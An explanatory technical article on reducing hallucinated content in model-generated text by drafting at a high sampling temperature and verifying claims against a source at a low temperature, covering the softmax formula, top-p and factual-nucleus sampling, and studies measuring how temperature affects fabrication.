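# Removing hallucinated content from model-generated text with a second, low-temperature verification pass

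## What the two-pass procedure is and when it is used

The two-pass procedure calls a language model twice, first to write a draft and then to check it against a source. The first call uses a high sampling temperature, which makes repeated drafts differ. The second uses a low temperature and deletes or hedges whatever the source does not support. The procedure is useful when someone needs many different texts about the same facts and each must be reliable.

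### How a model writes, and why drafts should vary

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature (T) and converts them into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which gives much the same text on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a higher temperature spreads probability over more tokens.

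Variation of this kind is often a nuisance in a single answer, but it matters a great deal in a collection of texts. A classifier trained on a thousand near-identical messages learns little more than it would from a few, and test cases that share one sentence pattern test little beyond that pattern.

In *ELTEX*, Razmyslovich, Murasheva and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write social media messages about cyberattacks in the blockchain industry. At temperatures from 0.0 to 0.6 the messages tended to repeat one another, and from 0.9 to 1.0 they often broke the required format. The team chose 0.8, but removing near-duplicates still cut roughly 16,030 messages to 11,465. *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026) reports a similar pattern for synthetic tweets about earthquakes. More tweets passed the workflow's checks at higher temperatures,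 mainly because more passed the check on textual diversity. Pass rates for location and damage level changed little, but those checks cover only details that the researchers had specified in advance, so they don't show whether tweets generated at higher temperatures also contained more invented details.

Temperature is one easy source of variety. The pipeline in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) instead varies the prompts, combining eighteen document types, six registers, three lengths and four stances towards a fact. From the 1,296 possible combinations, the researchers aim for about 500 documents per fact.

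### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Hallucination is content presented as fact in model-generated text that its source or the world does not support. Faithfulness is a text's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world. Definitions of hallucination often use only one of these standards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses factuality, defining hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any span of a summary that the input document does not support, even if it is true. Recent surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treat failures of the two as separate types of hallucination, though *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field still uses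 several overlapping classifications.

A summary can be factual but unfaithful to its source. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reproduces an article on asylum quotas that mentions a "Mr Juncker". BART, the model that summarised it, wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article.

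Such additions were common in the summarisers of that period. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries. About 68% followed from the article, 15.5% did not follow from it but were true, and 14.8% did not follow from it and were not true as far as the annotators could establish. About half of the additions were therefore true. A year earlier, Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of added content was wrong. The two results are not directly comparable, because Maynez and colleagues studied mostly weaker models and their annotators marked whole spans of text rather than single items. Neither result is a good guide to present models, but the share of true additions can vary widely, so content cannot be assumed false just because it is absent from the source.

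A separate term, unsupported claim, is therefore useful for a claim that the chosen evidence does not establish but that may still be true. Whoever sets up a checker has to choose that evidence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher in general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state what counts as the reference, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Evaluators can then label each claim true, false or unknown.

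A text is hallucinated under their definition only if it contains a false claim. They classify an addition that the reference doesn't address as unknown, whereas Maynez and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. Two teams could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same texts. A verification pass needs a rule for unknown additions under either definition, because they include details like Juncker's first name as well as pure invention.

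### The procedure in outline

The two-pass procedure takes a source S, a writing instruction, and a high and a low temperature, and returns an edited text, ideally with the checker's verdict on each claim.

1. Give the model S and the instruction at the high temperature. The model returns a draft, D.
2. Split D into claims c₁, …, cₙ. A claim is the smallest statement in the draft that can be judged by itself.
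3. At the low temperature, compare each claim with S and assign a verdict: supported, contradicted or not found.
4. Edit D according to the verdicts. Supported claims stay; the others call for deletion, a hedge (wording that lowers the certainty of a statement) or a correction. Return the edited text, D′.

Step 1 is the draft pass, and steps 2 to 4 are the verification pass. The verification pass can use a single prompt or a separate call for each step. The sequence runs once per text, so generating a hundred texts from the same source takes a hundred runs.

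Researchers already set temperature by stage in this way. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024), the generator runs at temperature 1 for diversity, while the selection step and the prompted hallucination detectors run at 0 to limit randomness. *Beyond True or False* (2025), which describes a system for analysing nuanced claims, uses a narrower gap, with 0.3 for classification and other structured tasks and 0.7 where the designers want a wider range of ideas. Both papers give consistency as the reason for the low setting. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a checker that misreads the source at temperature 0 will tend to misread it the same way on the next run.

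The following example is invented, and so is the bridge. The source reads:

> The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931. It is 212 metres long. It closed for repairs in 2019.

From this, the draft pass produces:

> Opened in 1931 by Mayor Ellis, the 212-metre Harrow Bridge closed in 2019 after a flood.

The draft keeps both dates and the length, but adds that Mayor Ellis opened the bridge and that a flood came before the closure. Both additions are plausible in a note on local history and are worded like the rest, so a reader without the source would have no reason to trust "1931" more than "Mayor Ellis".

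The mayor's name is also typical of what models get wrong. According to OpenAI, training on next-word prediction teaches models regular patterns such as spelling very well, but they can't use patterns to work out arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training text. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

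### Retraction in ordinary prompting practice

A basic version of the verification pass requires no special software. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guidance page for users of its Claude models, recommends having the model look for a supporting quote for each claim after it writes a response, and retract any claim it can't support. In the sample prompt, the model has to write a press release about a security product using only a set of product briefs and market reports. It then has to remove every claim for which it can't find a direct quote and mark each removal with empty square brackets.

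This is recognisably the same procedure, with a source, a draft, claims, a test and an edit. The added brackets are useful because they show where something was removed. Unlike the two-pass procedure, the sample prompt puts drafting and checking into one request, so both happen at the same temperature and the checker has the whole drafting process in its context. Its test is also stricter and can remove claims that the documents support, because a claim that follows only from two passages read together may have no single quote behind it.

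Anthropic gives no measurements for the technique. OpenAI's results for two 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, offer some indirect evidence that withholding claims can reduce errors. gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions and a wrong answer to 26%, while the older o4-mini declined only 1% and got 75% wrong. They answered almost the same share correctly, 22% and 24% respectively. Declining to answer differs from deleting a sentence afterwards, but in both cases the gain comes from leaving claims out rather than from improving the model's factual knowledge.

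### How it differs from neighbouring methods

When a check fails, local editing avoids most of the problems of regenerating the whole text. A new draft may lack the old error, but it also loses the sentences that were fine and can introduce new unsupported details, which then need checking. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) describes a correction call that receives the original draft, a list of violations and an instruction to make only minimal local edits. The violations concern rules and format, and the call runs only if there are at least two, so that one false alarm does not trigger an edit. That threshold would be too lax for factual claims, because a text with a single invented detail would go uncorrected. The system keeps the old draft if the correction comes back empty, and the paper presents this as a guarantee that correction never silently breaks a good response. That seems too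 strong, because a non-empty correction can still damage a correct sentence.

Anthropic also suggests running the same prompt several times and comparing the outputs. This can reveal suspect claims but does not determine what to do with them.

Many pipelines for synthetic data discard bad drafts whole, using filters that tend to be mechanical and take little compute. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) generated text at temperature 0.7 and dropped documents that were far too short or too long. Razmyslovich and colleagues dropped near-duplicates and messages that had strayed from their topic. Discarding works well for faults that affect a whole document, but less well for a false detail in an otherwise good one. If, for illustration, each claim in a draft had a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a draft with twenty claims would have a 0.95²⁰,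 or about 36%, chance of containing no unsupported claims. Discarding would throw away nearly two thirds of these drafts, whereas editing would remove an average of one claim per draft. Discarding would also favour short drafts with few claims, which would reduce the variety that the high temperature was meant to provide.

A pipeline can both edit documents and discard them. The one in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* has an editor pass followed by a mechanical filter that drops very short documents and any containing traces of their synthetic origin. The pipeline is meant to produce documents that assert a false fact convincingly, so the editor pass removes hedges and every allusion to the truth. An editing pass makes text consistent with whatever reference its designer has chosen, even an inaccurate one.

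Before the model writes anything, a retrieval system searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Liu and colleagues accept that this substantially reduces hallucination, particularly for questions about individual facts, but note that a model can still misinterpret the documents or fail to reconcile them with what it learned in training. BART, for example, had the asylum article as its input and still added a first name that the article didn't contain. Retrieval and verification are best seen as complements, since the verification pass can check the text against the retrieved documents.

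Some recent models do not let users choose the temperature, which is a practical obstacle to the procedure. Two AWS model cards, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, specify that temperature "must be 1.0 or unset" for these Anthropic models, released in June and September 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, according to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's user forum, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". Developers who use such models can still draft in one call and verify in another, but they would have to get variety from the prompts or run one of the two passes on a model that lets them set the temperature.

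## How temperature changes what a model writes

Temperature changes how often the software picks a token other than the top-scoring one. The model computes the same scores for a given piece of text at every temperature, so changing the setting neither adds nor removes knowledge. Whether picking a lower-scoring token leads to unsupported detail depends on which token has the top score.

### The formula

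The software converts the model's scores, or logits, into probabilities with a function known as the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and exp is the exponential function. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unmodified probabilities, pᵢ. The effect of any other temperature follows from these. Since exp(zᵢ / T) equals exp(zᵢ) raised to the power 1/T, and exp(zᵢ) is pᵢ multiplied by a constant that is the same for every token, the constant cancels:

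pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Changing the temperature means raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. This keeps the tokens in the same order of likelihood but changes the ratios between their probabilities. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared, which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. A token that is 3.5 times as likely as another at T = 1 becomes 12.25 times as likely at T = 0.5, but only about 2.3 times as likely at T = 1.5.

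*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) describes the two limits of temperature, T. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, every token in the vocabulary approaches the same probability. The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0, and software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the top token.

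### A worked case

Suppose at some point in a draft the supported token has a probability of 0.70 at T = 1, and two unsupported tokens have 0.20 and 0.10. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and then divides each by their sum, 0.54, to get the new probabilities. The last column of the table shows the chance of picking the supported token at ten such points in a row.

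| Temperature | Supported token | First unsupported token | Second unsupported token | Ten supported choices in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.586 | 0.254 | 0.160 | 0.5% |

Greedy decoding would pick the supported token every time. At T = 0.5, which many users would consider cautious, 62% of drafts would still contain at least one unsupported token.

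The last column treats the choices as independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation and warns that the true figure can be higher or lower, because a model's errors depend on one another. The warning matters if 0.70 is an average over all positions. If 0.70 is instead the chance that a choice is supported when every earlier choice was supported, the 2.8% holds, and dependence affects how many errors a faulty draft contains. If each unsupported choice raised the chance that the next would be unsupported from 0.30 to 0.50, the average number of unsupported choices in ten would rise from 3.0 to about 3.7.

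A real vocabulary is also far larger than three tokens and can exceed 100,000. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) describes an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but carry too much probability together. A high temperature makes this worse. Under the power rule, if the remaining 0.30 were spread evenly over 10,000 tokens instead of two, raising T to 1.5 would cut the top token's probability from 0.70 to about 0.08. Most of those 10,000 tokens would be nonsense in context, so the likely result is broken text rather than a plausible false detail.

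### Why a higher temperature could add unsupported detail

The argument that high temperatures cause unsupported detail has four premises:

1. Specific details come at points where many continuations are plausible.
2. At those points, each unsupported continuation is less probable than the supported one.
3. Sampling picks less probable tokens more often as T rises.
4. Later text builds on an early slip.

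The third premise follows from the formula if "less probable" means less probable than the top token. The other premises are claims about models and need evidence.

The first is well supported. In the note about the Harrow Bridge, the source gives the length, so "212" should get nearly all the probability where the length belongs. Nothing in the source says who opened the bridge, so after "Opened in 1931 by" the probability is likely to spread over many names. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this kind of spread as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as it spreads out. Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers without a source, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Entropy rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, from 0.57 to 1.39 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

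High entropy can also mean that many continuations are acceptable. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng et al., 2024) compares a model that is unsure who wrote a film with one about to begin a new sentence. The two distributions can look much the same, even though the film question has few correct answers and the sentence has many acceptable openings. A higher temperature adds errors in the first case and wanted variety in the second, so a single setting for the whole draft can't add the variety without the errors.

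*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second premise with arithmetic. The researchers took 100 problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved correctly under greedy decoding and examined the points where the most probable token was a whole number. In one solution, the most probable token for the price of some cleats was 20, which led to the correct total of 115. Replacing it with a less probable token, 30, led to the wrong total of 105. The experiment shows how one sampled token can spoil a correct answer, but not how often the premise holds, because it included only problems that greedy decoding had solved.

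### When the wrong token is the most probable

If the probabilities in the worked case are reversed, so that an unsupported token has 0.70 and the supported one 0.20, a lower temperature makes the error more likely. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the unsupported token to 0.907 and cuts the supported one to 0.074. Greedy decoding picks the unsupported token every time. Raising T to 1.5 lifts the supported token only to 0.254, so a higher temperature helps only a little.

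Models can give wrong answers with high certainty, even to questions they otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly and added a chatty introduction, for example from a child working on a school project. The model then got some of the questions wrong under greedy decoding, and 10% to 40% of these wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. About a fifth of the wrong answers from instruction-tuned Mistral 7B began with a token whose probability was at least 0.9. A later paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that 9% to 43% of errors were high-certainty.

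The researchers focus mainly on the model's certainty, because many methods for detecting hallucinations look for uncertainty. For temperature, the model's ranking of possible next tokens matters more. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, produced every error in the 2025 experiment, including the uncertain ones, so lowering the temperature could not have removed any of them. Removing the introduction from the prompt would have helped more, since the model could answer the question on its own.

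Lowering the temperature can also make a model less likely to write a supported claim, even when that claim is more probable overall than the unsupported one, because temperature acts on tokens, not meanings. Suppose four wordings of a supported claim start with different tokens, each with a probability of 0.15, while a single unsupported token has a probability of 0.40. The draft is supported 60% of the time at T = 1, 36% at T = 0.5, and never under greedy decoding.

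*Hallucinations in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, lists greedy and low-temperature decoding among the possible causes of hallucination, since they can make an already probable falsehood more likely to appear. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) first uses a calibration set to check that more probable outputs tend to be more correct. If they don't, its method stops relying on temperature and switches to a decoder that takes a verifier into account. Checking this before relying on temperature seems right, although the check covers the calibration set as a whole and can't guarantee that the more probable output is more likely to be correct at any particular point in a draft.

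### Errors that build on earlier errors

A model continues from its own earlier words, whether or not they are true. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified the answer. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, although their product is 9685. When asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. It produced the false multiplication because its answer already began with "No" and it had to continue from there.

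Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments with greedy decoding, and error rates were similarly high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Committing to an answer early was enough to cause these errors, even without random sampling.

Chakrabarti found the same tendency in longer answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 29% of claims were unsupported when they followed a supported claim, compared with 50% when they followed an unsupported one. The gap was much narrower in the smallest model, at 74% and 80%. These figures come only from answers that contained both kinds of claim, which partly controls for topics on which the model had no information, but some of the gap could still reflect difficult stretches within a topic. Chakrabarti therefore intervened in the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim, using a stronger model's probabilities to adjust the weaker model's choices.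 This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have come next, which is fairly strong evidence that the intervening text helps cause them.

Under greedy decoding, an unsupported claim also made another 1.4 to 2.1 times as likely, depending on the size of the model, in a small set of 32 prompts. A higher temperature can therefore cause more first errors, but the later errors don't depend on it. The later errors are also hard to detect from token probabilities, because entropy fell halfway back to its normal level within about one token of the first error. If a draft has already mentioned a Mayor Ellis without support, a sentence about the mayor's speech may be the most probable continuation, and a lower temperature would make it more likely.

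Chakrabarti's experiments did not cover text written from a supplied source. A model with a source in its prompt can return to that source after an error, so the figures may not apply to the two-pass procedure.

### Which errors a lower temperature can remove

A lower temperature can remove an error if the supported token was the most probable one and sampling picked another. It can't remove an error that greedy decoding would also make, such as a fact the model has learned wrongly or a passage of the source it misreads. For much the same reason, Freeman and colleagues, who work on industrial uses of language models, don't count temperature as a way of reducing hallucination. They note that a lower setting makes outputs more repeatable but can't correct missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model.

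The word choice that leads to a false detail often comes before the detail itself. Once a draft about a bridge reads "Opened in 1931 by", any name that follows is unsupported, and greedy decoding would only pick the most probable one. If the model had written a comma instead of "by", the sentence would have gone on to the bridge's length. A lower temperature would therefore have helped only if the comma had been more probable than "by".

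Someone with access to the model can check whether the drafting temperature caused an unsupported detail by keeping the text before it fixed and continuing greedily. If the detail returns, the temperature was not the cause. Troshin and colleagues use a similar comparison to define "sampling risk", which is the accuracy of a greedy continuation minus the expected accuracy when the software samples the next token and then continues greedily. If one wrong token always spoils the answer, the original worked case has a risk of 0.30 at T = 1 and 0.09 at T = 0.5. The reversed case has a risk of −0.20 at T = 1, because sampling sometimes avoids an error that greedy decoding always makes.

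Greedy decoding is a poor way to avoid the remaining slips in a draft, even when only one text is needed. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time the model repeats it, so decoding that always favours probable text can get stuck in a loop. Newer models are less prone to this, but greedy decoding would still remove the variety the draft pass is meant to provide.

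### Top-p sampling

Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, to avoid choosing from the unreliable tail of low-probability tokens. At each step, the software keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The set is smaller when a few tokens have most of the probability. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), top-p is the default in conversational systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually after temperature scaling.

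The result depends on whether the software applies temperature or top-p first. With temperature first and p = 0.9 in the original worked case, the supported token alone passes the threshold at T = 0.5, so the software always picks it. At T = 1, the top two tokens reach exactly 0.90 and the third drops out. At T = 1.5, the top two reach only 0.84, so all three stay and top-p has no effect. Applying top-p first would still remove the third token at T = 1.5 and raise the supported token's probability from 0.586 to about 0.70. In the reversed worked case, top-p at T = 0.5 discards the supported token.

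*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested top-p and similar methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The methods improved accuracy mainly for models whose answers at T = 1.3 ran on to the length limit or never reached a conclusion. Where accuracy held up, none of them beat plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0. The tests don't measure invented details, but they suggest that top-p is better at preventing broken text than fluent mistakes.

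### Factual-nucleus sampling and its successors

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, tried to make top-p more factual by reducing randomness as a sentence proceeds. They reasoned that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, while the words near the end have to fit what came before. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still become a true statement, but the model's ending, "a Lutheran minister", made it false. Their factual-nucleus sampling sets a separate p for the t-th token of each sentence:

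pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

The decay factor λ lowers the nucleus sampling threshold with each token, ω sets a floor, and the threshold returns to p at the start of each new sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. This reduces randomness without changing the temperature T.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. In the table, the error rate is the share of named entities in the output that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, so even a correct name counts as an error if the article does not mention it. Diversity is the proportion of four-token sequences that are distinct.

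| Method | Named-entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, settings above | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling made nearly as few errors as greedy decoding, and its output was much more diverse, though well short of top-p's. Greedy decoding itself still had a high error rate, so sampling methods like these leave many errors in place. Even a much larger model invented facts and confused similar names under greedy decoding, for example by saying that a film was based on a novel by Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks.

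A word's position in a sentence is a rough guide to its risk of being hallucinated. In the bridge note, "by Mayor Ellis" comes near the start, while the nucleus is still wide. The method now serves mainly as a baseline for newer ones, as in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025).

Later methods try to estimate the risk of hallucination at each token. For REAL sampling, Chang and colleagues trained a small model on the entropies of language models of several sizes to predict how uncertain an infinitely large model would be there. If the model writing the text is much more uncertain than predicted, missing knowledge is probably the cause, and REAL sampling lowers p. If its uncertainty is close to the prediction, many continuations are probably acceptable and p can stay high. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REAL sampling improved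 both factuality and diversity over ordinary top-p.

Troshin and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the model's internal states to predict sampling risk, and switched to greedy decoding wherever the risk was high. On mathematics problems, this balanced accuracy and diversity better than the standard methods, particularly at higher temperatures. The classifier learns from problems whose final answers software can check, and a note about a bridge has no such answer. The method also falls back on the most probable token, which doesn't help when that token is wrong.

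Other work makes the cut-off independent of temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) discards every token below a sharp drop in the ranked logits, so a higher temperature can't bring tail tokens back. La Rosa points out that the published tests show clear differences from older methods only above T = 2, far higher than most systems use. Like top-p, the method uses the model's own ranking without access to the source, so it can't distinguish a supported name from an invented one that scores higher.

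## Whether hotter sampling produces more unsupported claims in practice

The formula shows that a higher temperature makes lower-ranked tokens more likely, but not how many unsupported claims result. In tests of short answers at temperatures up to 1, the effect is usually a percentage point or two, and its direction varies. Some tests of longer text show a clearer rise, though they use small models and rough measures.

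### Answering questions from documents

The largest test is fairly close to the two-pass procedure, because the model has a source in its prompt. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting. Every model answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, and those that could handle longer inputs were also tested on 128,000 or 200,000. The test used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input.

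Roig first created the facts in a database, then used templates to turn them into documents and questions, so software could mark every answer without relying on another model's judgement. Some questions were fabrication probes, which have no answer in the documents. A probe might concern something that appears nowhere in them, such as the length of a second bridge when the source describes only the Harrow Bridge. Another might concern a detail that one document lacks, such as who opened the Harrow Bridge. The correct response is that the documents don't contain the answer, and the fabrication rate is the share of probes that a model gets wrong.

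Roig compared the temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. T = 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them (60%), but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 (53%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can "actively increase hallucination rates for the majority of models".

That conclusion is too strong. The 53% is a combined figure for three higher settings, compared with T = 0 alone, and some models count several times because they ran on more than one type of hardware. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings might be expected to come out best about a quarter of the time, but T = 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of combinations. This doesn't show that T = 0 is better, because chance alone would make it come out best or worst more than a quarter of the time. Eight greedy runs largely repeat one another,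 so their average is less stable than the average of eight varied runs.

The differences were mostly small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. For 28 of the 35 models, the fabrication rate at the most accurate settings was less than 1 point above the model's lowest rate at any setting. The largest gap was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which fabricated answers to 53.0% of probes at its most accurate settings and 49.5% at its lowest. Roig also picked the best hardware in each case, so temperature may account for only part of these gaps. These fabrication gaps don't show how bad the worst temperature was, but Roig gives a fuller example for DeepSeek V3.1. With 128,000 tokens of documents, its fabrication rate rose from 7.7% at T = 0 to 9.8% at T = 1.

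The choice of model and the length of the source mattered far more than temperature. At 32,000 tokens, the models' lowest fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% at 32,000 tokens to 69.5% at 200,000. A model's skill at finding facts did not reliably predict how often it fabricated. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the questions that had an answer in a single document, but their lowest fabrication rates were 49.5% and 3.4%. Someone who wants fewer invented details in the drafts should therefore try another model or a shorter source before lowering the temperature.

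### Endless repetition at T = 0

With long documents, T = 0 had a more obvious drawback. Some models repeated themselves until they reached the maximum output length. Roig counted every answer that reached this limit as a failure of this kind. The table shows the percentage of such answers for four of the models most affected.

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
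| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507), 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to about one question in seven. Such failures were roughly 48 times as common at T = 0 as at T = 1 for GLM 4.7, but only 1.6 times as common for Qwen3 4B. Eight of the ten models with notable failure rates failed less often with each increase in temperature. The likely cause is the kind of loop that Holtzman and colleagues described, which sampling can break by picking a less probable token.

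The problem matters at least as much for the verification pass as for the draft pass, because only the checker runs at a low temperature. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise for answering questions. A checker could also work with shorter extracts from the source, since most models rarely had this problem at 32,000 tokens.

### Answering questions from memory

Temperature also made little difference when models had no documents to consult. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remember obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, which appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. The researchers asked each model to give every version it knew and to admit when it knew none, and a second model graded the answers. An answer counted as complete recall if it contained every accepted version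 and nothing wrong, and as failed recall if it contained no accepted version or included a wrong one.

The study's main purpose was to compare models, but the researchers also ran four of them at T = 0 and T = 1 on all 1,094 questions, keeping every other setting the same.

| Model | Complete recall, T = 0 | Complete recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
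| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point in every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Failed recall is a closer measure of hallucination, although it also includes answers in which the model admitted it didn't know. It was higher at T = 1 for three of the four models, by at most 1.4 points, and slightly lower for Gemma.

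Individual answers can change even when the total stays the same. The significance test compares how many questions gained complete recall with how many lost it, and these changes can cancel out. A higher temperature may therefore change which drafts contain an error without changing how many do. This could even be an advantage for a collection of texts, because at T = 0 the same false detail would tend to appear in every draft.

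### Longer answers and descriptions

Most models were also stable when they wrote longer answers from a supplied source, but one was not. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave four older models health and biomedical questions with relevant passages. They broke each answer and its passage into simple facts, each stating a relation between two things, and scored the similarity of the two sets from 0 to 1.

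Falcon-7B's score fell from 0.646 at T = 0 to 0.520 at T = 1 on the consumer health questions, and from 0.556 to 0.457 on the biomedical questions. The other three models, versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral, lost at most 0.033 on either set. Several scores were highest at T = 0.3, so even the small declines were not steady.

All four models have about 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Falcon, the baseline for three instruction-tuned models, already had the lowest scores at T = 0. It may have given less probability to the supported tokens, which would make sampling more likely to pick unsupported ones. The scores can't be converted into a share of unsupported claims, because an answer also becomes less similar to its source when it leaves facts out. But the similarity of Falcon's answers to the reference answers also fell, from 0.604 to 0.466 on the consumer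 health questions, so the decline probably wasn't just a change in which facts they included.

In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that hallucination can rise with temperature. They were studying whether inaccurate descriptions of molecules could still help models predict the molecules' properties. Llama-3.1-8B described each molecule in ordinary language from a line of chemical notation, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. A separate model measured how consistent each description was with a reference text, and consistency fell as the temperature rose.

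The reference texts weaken this result somewhat. They came from MolT5, a model trained to describe molecules, so a correct statement missing from MolT5's description could count as a hallucination. Most of the content also disagreed with the references at an ordinary temperature of 0.6, where average consistency was between about 7% and 14% for six of the seven models and 21% for the seventh, which specialised in chemistry. General models therefore did badly at this task anyway, and a lower temperature would not have made the descriptions reliable.

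### Texts with fewer details to check

Error counts can mislead if one set of texts contains fewer details than another. The draft "The Harrow Bridge opened in the last century and later closed for repairs" contains no errors, but it leaves out both dates and the length. If texts become vaguer at a higher temperature, errors per text could fall even though the remaining details are no more reliable.

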